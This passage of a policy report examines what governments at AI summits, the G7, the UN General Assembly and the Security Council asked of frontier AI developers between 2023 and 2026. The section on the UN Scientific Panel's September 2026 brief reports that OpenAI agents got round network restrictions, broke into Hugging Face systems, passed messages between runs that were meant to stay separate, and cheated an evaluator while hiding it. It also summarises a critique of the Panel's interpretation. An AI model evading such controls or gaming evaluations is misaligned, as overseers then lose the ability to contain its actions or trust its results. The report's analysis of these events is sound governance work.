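Governments at Seoul also tried to build up their own expertise. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the EU and ten countries, including Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea and Singapore, agreed to work together on the science of AI safety. The ministerial statement added plans for their institutes to share evaluation datasets and set common testing guidelines.

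The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. American, British and Singaporean experts led its first joint test, which assessed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The exercises taught smaller institutes how to run comparable tests. Testing in several languages is useful because a model that refuses a harmful request in English may well comply in another language. But Llama 3.1 is open-weight, so the institutes did not need Meta's permission to test it. The exercise gave members no new access to unreleased models, and the network has no power to demand it.

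In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes its technical work fairly well but no longer includes the word "safety".

### The G7 at Evian

When G7 leaders met at Evian, France, on 15–17 June 2026, the members other than the United States were more concerned about Washington's recent restrictions on foreign access to the most advanced American models than about company reports. On the last day, the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined the leaders for a working session, which the G7 Research Group describes as the first of its kind. French President Emmanuel Macron urged the leaders to regulate advanced AI together. According to Newsday (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman called for an "international forum" in which countries could draw up the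 rules.

In the passage on frontier models in their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), G7 leaders addressed their request to their own finance ministers and central bank governors. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that officials were to assess how the models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Developers could help with that assessment, but the leaders gave them no task or deadline in the passage.

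In the talks, the Europeans mainly wanted permission to use the models. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would open advanced American models to other countries. These partners would be customers, unlike the trusted actors in the Seoul commitments, who would learn about a model's dangers. At a lunch with the executives, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Americans it was in both sides' interest that "our citizens and companies can safely use the best AI models" (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

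## Did safety requests weaken at the Paris and New Delhi summits, and why?

The AI summits had already moved in the same direction before G7 leaders discussed access to American models at Evian. At Bletchley and Seoul, governments had made at least some requests of developers about severe risks, but they made none in the declarations from the next two summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

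The table covers the main texts from each summit, including the ministers' statements and company promises that accompanied the leaders' declarations.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Help with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | Only risks to "information integrity" | None named |
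| Testing | Before and after release, with a role for governments | Governments promote external evaluations | Not mentioned | Companies test in more languages |
| Thresholds | None | Companies set their own; ministers plan shared ones | None | None |
| Duties of developers | Encouraged to disclose plans for reducing harmful capabilities | Promise to publish safety frameworks | None added | Promise to publish data on how people use AI |
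| Main new subjects | Safety institutes, scientific report | Network of institutes | Energy, jobs, public-interest AI | Affordable access, skills, shared tools |

Safety requests weakened mostly in the texts that accompanied the leaders' declarations. The declarations themselves lost only the Bletchley Declaration's one weak request for transparency and its warning about catastrophic harm. The firmer language of 2023 and 2024 was in the testing statement, the company commitments and the ministers' plan for thresholds, and neither Paris nor New Delhi produced a successor to any of these.

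### What France wanted

France planned a broader summit than the first two. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit*, it was meant to establish scientific foundations, solutions and standards for more sustainable AI in the public interest. The IEEE Computer Society lists three objectives: reliable AI for a wide range of users, environmentally sustainable AI, and an inclusive framework for global governance. Safety testing could have fitted under the third, but France did not make it a main aim.

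France also had a commercial aim. A French presidential text reposted by IEU Monitoring (2025) called for a coalition of companies that would help Europe produce future "champions" in AI. In his closing speech, President Macron favoured cutting red tape, although DW reports that he still saw a need for regulation to make AI trustworthy.

The resulting statement, which is separate from the Paris declaration of November 2026, mostly mentions past work on safety. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), participants "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. The only risks they promise to keep addressing are those to information integrity. They also promise to "continue the work on AI transparency", without saying who should disclose what.

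The companies' safety frameworks were due that same week. In the statement, the governments did not name the signatories that had missed the deadline or ask them for their frameworks. One of the statement's six priorities includes avoiding market concentration, which concerns the largest developers, but the governments did not ask them to do anything about it.

Canada's copy of the Paris statement lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The countries include China, India, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Singapore, Australia, Norway and Finland. The United States and the UK did not sign.

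### Why the UK and the US refused

Downing Street agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign because it felt that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated both reasons almost word for word in a July 2025 letter. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

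The Paris statement contains nothing about national security, which supports the second complaint. Even so, many people doubted the UK government's explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, and the fact-checking charity Full Fact criticised the refusal in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

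The timing also led to suspicions that Britain was following the United States. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that the day before the refusal, after the American objections had become public, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said Britain was still negotiating. The next day, the prime minister's spokesperson said they "were not aware of the US reasons or position". BusinessCloud quoted another Downing Street statement: "This isn't about the US." There is no direct evidence to the contrary, but a year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer on global governance and does not mention national security either, so the two stated reasons can't have been decisive in every case.

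The United States gave no formal reasons, according to the Law Gazette. The best available evidence of its reasons is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. He warned against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime" and said that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also cautioned other countries against cheap technology from authoritarian states.

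Going by what they said, the British and US governments wanted opposite things. A text with more on security might have won over Britain, but any new duties for developers would probably have made it even less acceptable to the United States.

### What India wanted

India was the first Global South country to host one of these summits. *From Safety to Impact* (Bhatt, 2026), a review of the series for the Carnegie Endowment, finds that the main concern had shifted by then to spreading AI and using it for development. The Indian government chose the motto "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" and wanted poorer countries to get affordable computing, useful applications and trained workers.

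India also wanted investment. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that Electronics Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology in India over two years. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind came to speak, and several American companies announced deals. Because India was courting these companies, it had some reason not to embarrass them, though it also had their attention.

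The declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It comes closest to these subjects in a paragraph on "secure and trusted AI", where the participants recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks. They also welcome a shared collection of tools and benchmarks that any country can adapt. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the declaration does not require anyone to disclose test results or open a model to outsiders.

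A revised draft dated 10 February, circulated in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contained that paragraph in its final form. If any government negotiated weaker wording, it did so before the summit began.

On 21 February, India counted 88 countries and international organisations that had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and three days later it counted 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's longer list has 90 countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the UK, plus the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

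The American endorsement looks odd given the US delegation's public statements. White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests the endorsement might show some openness to voluntary cooperation, even though the administration rejects binding international rules. The endorsement committed Washington to very little, since the declaration placed no duties on American companies.

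### What companies promised in New Delhi

India also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a separate set of voluntary promises. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian organisations Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI.

The companies first promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, which governments could use to study the effects on jobs and productivity. According to *The Big Picture*, an analysis by the consultancy The Asia Group, the findings are due by the next summit, and companies are expected to report their progress through channels such as the Hiroshima questionnaire. This is a request for disclosure with named companies and a deadline, but a company could meet it in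 full without revealing anything about what its models can do if misused.

The companies' second promise was to strengthen their testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls this a first of its kind and credits years of research and advocacy. Like the institutes' joint tests in several languages, this testing could help make models safer as well as more useful. But the companies would run the tests themselves, and the promise gives no outsider a right to check the results.

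### Was this a retreat from safety?

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the New Delhi outcome fell well short. He told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of it reached the official outcome. Some policymakers at the summit said it felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI risk, was more positive, calling it "a good sign" that there were any commitments and hoping they would lead to binding agreements.

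Defenders of the later summits' aims have a good case. Brookings writes that much of the world wants to use AI and fears being excluded by economic and regulatory barriers, or by systems that do not fit its needs. The Bletchley agenda did little for a health ministry that can't afford a model, or whose patients speak a language the model handles badly. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing start-up, told Perrigo that she liked the Indian framing because it made welfare and happiness credible subjects for an AI summit.

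Wider membership is a weaker explanation for the missing requests. At Bletchley, the United States and China had both accepted the warning about catastrophic harm. Most of the countries that joined later have no frontier developer to protect, so they had as much reason as Britain to want information from foreign developers. The hosts also did not need every country to agree on one text, since a smaller group at Bletchley had issued its own statement on testing. India used a similar method for its company commitments and could have tried to add a promise on safety tests.

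The hosts' priorities probably explain much of the change in Paris. American pressure may have shaped the drafting, but the United States refused to sign the final text even though its passage on safety was weak. In New Delhi, the voluntary language made it easier for the United States to endorse the text. By then many middle powers were also more worried about losing access to American technology than about testing it. Nolan links this fear in Europe to President Trump's efforts to acquire Greenland. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the summit that every organisation using AI needed control of its own "turn-on and turn-off button".

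Middle powers also had little leverage. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier AI was so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that nothing forced those countries into a global conversation. But that was already true in 2023, when Britain obtained at least a promise of testing, so it can't explain the whole change.

### Did the safety work move elsewhere?

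Another defence is that technical bodies had taken over the safety work, leaving the summits free for other subjects. This is partly true, since the institutes, their network and the International AI Safety Report, which Bhatt traces to the first two summits, continued after leaders turned to other subjects. A second edition of the report came out shortly before the New Delhi summit.

But this work did not replace the missing requests, because the institutes and the report still depended on what developers chose to share, and neither could commit a government to demand more.

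In 2025 the two leading institutes also changed their names. On 14 February, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not deal with freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. Its 2024 tests partly support this, since they had already covered biology and cyberattacks.

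The United States went further in June, when it announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that national security had too often been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still make voluntary testing agreements with developers and examine risks from cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. But the Commerce Department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Middle powers had relied on the institute as a testing partner, and it was now expected to resist some of the rules they might write.

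### The next summit

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: using AI for prosperity and progress for all, and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. The United Arab Emirates will host the sixth summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

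The Swiss plan puts the word "safe" back among the summit's main aims, but the published priorities do not mention testing or thresholds. Federal Councillor Albert Rosti has said that Switzerland wants "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue (NDTV, *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*, 2026). The usage findings that companies promised in New Delhi are due at the Geneva summit, and the hosts could start with those.

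## What have General Assembly texts asked of AI developers?

The UN General Assembly's four main texts on civilian AI, adopted between March 2024 and August 2025, don't ask developers to share their safety test results, open their models to outside testers, or report their own accidents. Unlike an AI summit, where the host decides whom to invite, the Assembly gives all 193 member states a vote, and neither the United States nor China has a veto. Middle powers and developing countries could therefore pass a resolution making these requests even if both countries objected. It would be only a recommendation, but it would have the support of most countries.

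### The American and Chinese resolutions

The United States led the first text, resolution 78/265, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. More than 120 other states backed it, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the UK sponsored the draft when it was submitted, so they share responsibility for the wording.

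*Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, a 2024 UN General Assembly resolution, addresses companies directly in one paragraph, which "encourages the private sector to adhere to applicable international and domestic laws" and to follow the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a set of voluntary standards from 2011. The first request adds nothing to companies' existing legal obligations. Under the Guiding Principles, companies should check how their business affects people's rights, but the resolution does not explain what that would involve for an AI model.

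The more relevant passages are in a long list of things that the Assembly encourages member states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" to do. Three of them resemble the requests made at Bletchley:

- On testing, they should encourage measures to evaluate systems and reduce risks before deployment. The Assembly is therefore encouraging governments to encourage testing, and it does not mention who would run the tests.
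- On incidents, they should encourage ways for "end-users and third parties" to report faults and misuse. A hospital that noticed a fault would have somewhere to report it, but a developer that found the same fault in its own laboratory would not have to tell anyone.
- On disclosure, they should promote the "disclosure of mechanisms of risk monitoring and management". As at Bletchley, this covers a company's methods but not its test results.

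In its firmest sentence on AI, the Assembly "calls upon" states and, where applicable, other stakeholders to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Following this could mean withdrawing a product. But nobody is responsible for deciding which systems the sentence covers, so a developer can conclude that its own are not covered.

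China led the second resolution, 78/311, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, again without a vote. The resolution is about capacity-building, meaning the skills, equipment and money a country needs to build or use AI. China Daily's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gives the number of co-sponsors as more than 140.

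The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) encourages "Governments, the private sector" and many others to "strengthen international cooperation" on AI capacity-building. Companies could respond with training courses or cheaper services. This would give poorer countries more access to AI as users, but no more information about its dangers.

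Both resolutions mention a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In the American text, the Assembly only "recognizes the need" for more collaboration to provide one, while in the Chinese text it "calls upon the international community" to do so. The United States was restricting China's purchases of advanced chips at the time, which may explain the stronger verb.

### The Global Digital Compact

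The Global Digital Compact followed on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad political agreement on international cooperation. Euronews (2024) reported that it too passed without a vote, but the negotiations were difficult. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*, more than ten states broke the "silence procedure", under which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. Russia also submitted a last-minute amendment to the Pact.

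The Compact covers digital technology in general, from internet connections to social media, and asks more of companies than the other three texts do. It calls on technology companies and developers to work out accountability frameworks for their industry, in consultation with governments and others, and to commit to public reports that can be audited. It also calls on them to publicise the measures they are taking against harmful AI-generated content, such as labelling.

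An auditable report would be a step from disclosure towards verification, and "call on" is stronger than "encourage". But the companies would help write their own framework, and the Compact does not specify who would audit the reports. It also does not ask specifically for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, so a developer could publish a thorough report on hate speech and omit those results.

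### Resolution 79/325

The Compact also provided for two new UN bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly set them up on 26 August 2025 and, according to the UN's library record, did so without a vote.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) explicitly mentions companies in only one request. It "encourages" states, "the private sector" and other donors to support the Panel and the Dialogue with voluntary contributions "that are made public". The request does not ask developers to disclose anything about their models.

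The resolution sets much stricter rules for the scientists. It "requires" every candidate for the Panel to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial ones, and to keep disclosing them if appointed.

| Text | Request to companies | Kind of request | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 (March 2024) | Obey the law and respect human rights; where applicable, help promote testing and disclosure of risk management | Disclosure of methods | "Encourages" |
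| Resolution 78/311 (July 2024) | Help developing countries build capacity | None of the three | "Encourages" |
| Global Digital Compact (September 2024) | Commit to auditable reports; publicise action on harmful AI content | Disclosure, with a possible audit | "Call on" |
| Resolution 79/325 (August 2025) | Give money to the Panel and the Dialogue | None of the three | "Encourages" |

None of the four texts names a developer or sets a capability threshold, and a company that ignores them faces no penalty. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* applies only "in the non-military domain", and the three resolutions have similar limits. This is awkward for frontier models because a developer can sell the same model to a bank and a defence ministry, but a UN body can study only the bank's use of it.

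### How the Scientific Panel works

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends a list of candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four seats. Employees of AI companies may serve if they declare their interests, but UN staff may not.

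The Panel's members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Panel produces one report a year, and shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. Its work should be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning it can set out options for governments but should not recommend one.

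The Panel has no power to obtain information from developers. The Assembly gave it the job of "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and the resolution does not require companies to answer the Panel's questions, hand over test results or let it try a model. The Panel may consult outside experts informally, and a company could volunteer information that way. The International AI Safety Report has the same weakness, but the Panel has a broader mandate from the Assembly.

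The Panel's independence from governments is better protected. The UN provides a secretariat, but *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, says that the Panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". A government could object to a finding but could not remove it.

### What the Panel published in 2026

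The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issued its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), at the start of July 2026. The report describes its task as documenting where scientists agree and disagree. According to Reuters's summary in Business Standard, *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), its main warning was that AI is developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, so there is no guarantee that it will not cause catastrophic harm.

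When the United Nations launched the report, its technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the uneven spread of AI's benefits was now "independently verified". The Panel can check published research on such questions, but it can't verify what a developer says about its own unreleased model.

The Panel published its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September. It dealt with the OpenAI agents that had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the Panel's page on the brief, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got round network restrictions between May and July. They exchanged messages across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, without a human directing the individual steps.

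Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for a loss of control: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the people in charge intended), the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together in a real system. The Panel found that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could stop more capable ones. It did not estimate how likely or how soon a severe loss of control might be.

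The brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. These sources were reasonable, and METR's work meant that the Panel did not depend only on the companies' accounts. But the Panel did not investigate the matter itself. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed nothing, it would have had far less to analyse and might not have written a brief.

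The Panel notes that AI failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. This is a good argument for asking developers everywhere to report incidents to a shared body, but the Panel did not request this because it may not prescribe policy. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options. The headline of Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a reposted UN News story, is therefore a little misleading, although one Panel member quoted in the press release did call for new safeguards.

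In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and Ericson argue that the Panel misread the incident and that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They say harmful shortcuts were to be expected because the company gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules poorly. They also object to the Panel's use of the agents' written reasoning as evidence of motives. They think the Panel should have put more weight on the company's legal liability, which would justify action without settling the debate about catastrophic risk.

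The disagreement affects what a foreign government should ask for. If the main problem is how training shapes an agent's goals, officials need test results and better research. If it is careless management, they need to know who approved the tests, which warnings the staff raised and what security was in place. The Panel's position is less one-sided than its critics suggest. In the press release, the Panel calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson", and in the brief it discusses liability, though it sees difficulties in proving causation and defining reasonable care. Still, the critics' approach has one practical advantage, which is that a court can often order a company to produce its records, while the Panel cannot.

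### The Global Dialogue

States launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*. Its first full meeting was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The week before, the Panel's co-chairs presented their preliminary report at a United Nations press conference.

The Dialogue is open to governments and "all relevant stakeholders", which includes companies. Its topics include safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, transparency and accountability, so a minister from Canada or Korea can use it to publicly ask a developer for its test results. But the developer has no duty to attend or answer. The meeting lasts at most two days, and its two co-chairs write the closing summary themselves, so the summary could include a request that no other government has agreed to.

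The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, could produce a firmer outcome. Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. These understandings will inform the Assembly's review of the Compact, when states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Middle powers that want a common request for incident reports could propose one in the consultations.

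### Developing countries and a share in the rules

Many developing countries' main complaint is that others write the rules. Seven rich democracies issued the Hiroshima code, and a similarly small group of governments joined the testing meeting at Bletchley. The American and Chinese resolutions both call for supporting developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" in the bodies that govern AI.

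Resolution 79/325 gives developing countries one of the two co-chair positions on the Panel and at each Dialogue, and asks donors to help pay their representatives' travel costs. This is a firmer result than anything the Assembly has obtained from developers, perhaps because the UN can arrange it without a company's consent.

Asking for a share in making the rules differs from asking for disclosure, though the two demands can support each other. A country without its own testing institute gains little from permission to test a model, but it could use a common reporting system if it had a say in what the reports covered. The two demands can also compete for attention. A government that needs affordable computing and training may not want to use its influence to seek disclosure of OpenAI's virus tests, and the long passages on capacity-building in the Assembly's texts reflect that priority.

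### The American position and the 2026 general debate

The United States went from leading the first resolution to warning against UN governance of AI. In September 2026, at a Security Council meeting on frontier AI, Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) quotes the remark, which echoes his speech in New Delhi. The Trump administration was already in office when the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025, but this is weak evidence of American support, because adoption without a vote means only that no state insisted on one. The resolution did not require American companies to cooperate with either body.

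Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the 2026 general debate, the yearly session in which leaders address the Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Four years earlier, only five delegations raised it. In its summary, the UN named "control, accountability and equitable access" as the main concerns.

The count measures how much attention AI received, not how many middle powers made a specific request. A leader who spent one sentence praising AI in farming counts the same as one who demanded that developers report every serious accident. Even a call for "accountability" could mean a new law, a published report or better behaviour.

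At least five of the nine middle powers most active on frontier AI (Australia, Canada, Finland, Norway and Singapore) joined a separate statement that autumn rather than wait for the Assembly to agree on one. A smaller group can agree on a text faster, but it lacks the Assembly's main advantage, the support of countries that have no AI industry and no seat at most other meetings.

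## What have middle powers asked for in the Security Council?

Unlike the General Assembly, the UN Security Council can make decisions that all member states must carry out. It held high-level meetings on AI in July 2023, December 2024, September 2025 and September 2026, chaired in turn by the UK, the United States, South Korea and France. Ministers from middle powers mostly called for common rules and for human control over weapons. In the published accounts, their clearest request about developers was Britain's general call for transparency at the 2026 meeting, where the heads of two American developers asked governments for much more.

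To create a duty for anyone, the Council has to adopt a resolution containing a binding decision; a speech is not enough. Adoption takes nine of the 15 votes and no vote against from a permanent member (China, France, Russia, the UK or the United States), so the United States or China could single-handedly block a resolution on frontier developers. A resolution would normally reach companies through national law. In 2004, for example, the Council ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. None of the four AI meetings led to a resolution of that kind.

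The veto does not apply to procedural votes, however, and the presidency passes to a different member each month. A middle power with a seat can therefore usually get a subject discussed even if a permanent member would rather avoid it. Britain and France always have a seat. Japan's last two-year term ended in December 2024 and Korea's ended a year later, so neither was a member when the Council turned to frontier AI in 2026.

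### The first three meetings

Britain called the Council's first formal meeting on AI, on 18 July 2023, as it prepared for the Bletchley summit. Foreign Secretary James Cleverly, who chaired the meeting, told members that AI's biggest effects were still to come (*United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence*). He wanted countries to consider the risks and decide how to reduce them "through coordinated action", according to IET's *UN officials call for AI regulation during Security Council meeting*. His request was to governments, as Britain was already dealing with the companies separately.

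The other members seem to have asked little of developers, judging by Diplo Foundation's *UNSC meeting*, a machine-generated summary that may contain errors. Japan spoke of trustworthy AI centred on people and, like France and China, supported a role for the UN. Ecuador and Malta wanted humans to keep control of weapons. The United Arab Emirates wanted rules but warned that too many could stifle innovation in emerging countries. Russia doubted that the Council should discuss AI yet. The summary includes no request from any member for test results or access to a model.

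Two invited speakers went further. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for common measures on the "transparency, accountability and oversight of AI systems" and welcomed the idea of a new UN body to monitor them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private sector actors". He wanted governments to build their own expertise, work on tests for dangerous abilities and safety flaws, and find ways to hold developers accountable.

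The United States chaired the second meeting, in December 2024. According to the United Nations transcript, Secretary of State Antony Blinken accepted that his country, as home to the leading technology companies, had a responsibility to influence how AI developed. He pointed to voluntary promises that American companies had made to the US government, such as protecting their models from hackers, and credited Japan's leadership for the G7 code of conduct that built on them. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, James Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership on AI governance.

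The company testimony that day was very different from Clark's. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk. He wanted governments to align their rules so that the rules did not hinder open-source models, though he agreed that models must be rigorously tested. Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time.

South Korea held a debate on AI as the main event of its Security Council presidency in September 2025, with President Lee Jae Myung in the chair. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi as the invited speakers. Lee compared AI to a tiger cub that might grow into a predator or a beloved companion. Korea had helped obtain written promises from named companies as host of the Seoul summit 16 months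 earlier, but Lee makes no request of developers in the United Nations' press summary of the debate, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

That summary covers statements by 21 governments. In it, only Panama's foreign minister asks for transparency in how companies and others develop AI, through an international regulatory framework. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asks for global rules to limit the effects of "a few countries and private companies wielding such immense power". Panama's is the only request for disclosure, and it is a loose one. The summary records no requests for verification or for access to models for testing, and no government in it names a developer.

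The summary is selective. A longer review by the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, found that many countries spoke strongly about accountability and transparency in developing and using AI. But much of the debate was about war. Poland wanted the Council to take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict, and Portugal insisted on human control over the use of force. Britain's David Lammy, in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "on the horizon". In the UN's account, his answer was "resilience", which a country builds at home.

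Some members tried to keep the Council discussing AI. Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued a joint statement on 31 December 2025 recognising AI's potential and the risks of its irresponsible use. Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) reports that the Council also held an informal discussion on 2 September 2026. Neither the statement nor the discussion imposed any obligations.

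### France's meeting on frontier AI

On 23 September 2026, France convened the first Council meeting devoted to the safety of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired it. The Council's job is to keep international peace, so France had to explain why a commercial technology belonged there. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that AI gives more people access to expertise in computing, biology and chemistry that could be used for harmful as well as peaceful ends. Recent incidents strengthened its case, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and an intrusion into an Australian government website that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed that day.

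Barrot said that AI's capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Taken literally, that could mean slowing a developer down until safety research catches up. He also urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism to govern AI.

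Barrot may have wanted some form of verification. The Chinese phrase that Xinhua uses for oversight, *baozhang jiandu*, is also the standard term for nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»* reports that Barrot compared the situation to the start of the atomic age and said the world must regulate AI as it had the atom. But Xinhua's phrase is a translated paraphrase, Barrot's atomic-age remark is a comparison, and neither account describes who would inspect whom.

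British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband came closer to a direct request. He said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and AI companies are transparent, and must get better at guarding against accidents. He also said that technology leaders were right to warn governments that the industry could not be left to prevent disasters alone.

Miliband asked for disclosure, but the press accounts mention no specific test result or report that he wanted, and no deadline. Neither he nor Barrot is reported to have named a developer in a request, although the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took part. Coverage focused on the permanent members and the guests, so the elected members may have asked for more than was reported.

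### What the company heads asked for

The guests were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio, now co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel. The table lists their main requests alongside those of the two ministers. It is based mostly on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

| Speaker | Request | Kind |
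|---|---|---|
| Miliband (UK) | Transparency from AI companies | Disclosure |
| Barrot (France) | Common rules and oversight within the UN | Possibly verification |
| Altman (OpenAI) | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks; fast incident reporting; secure channels for sharing threats | Mainly disclosure |
| Amodei (Anthropic) | Systems that let states assess models and verify commitments; global testing standards; notice of serious incidents | Disclosure, access and verification |
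| Delangue (Hugging Face) | Standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents; mandatory sharing of full agent traces | Disclosure |
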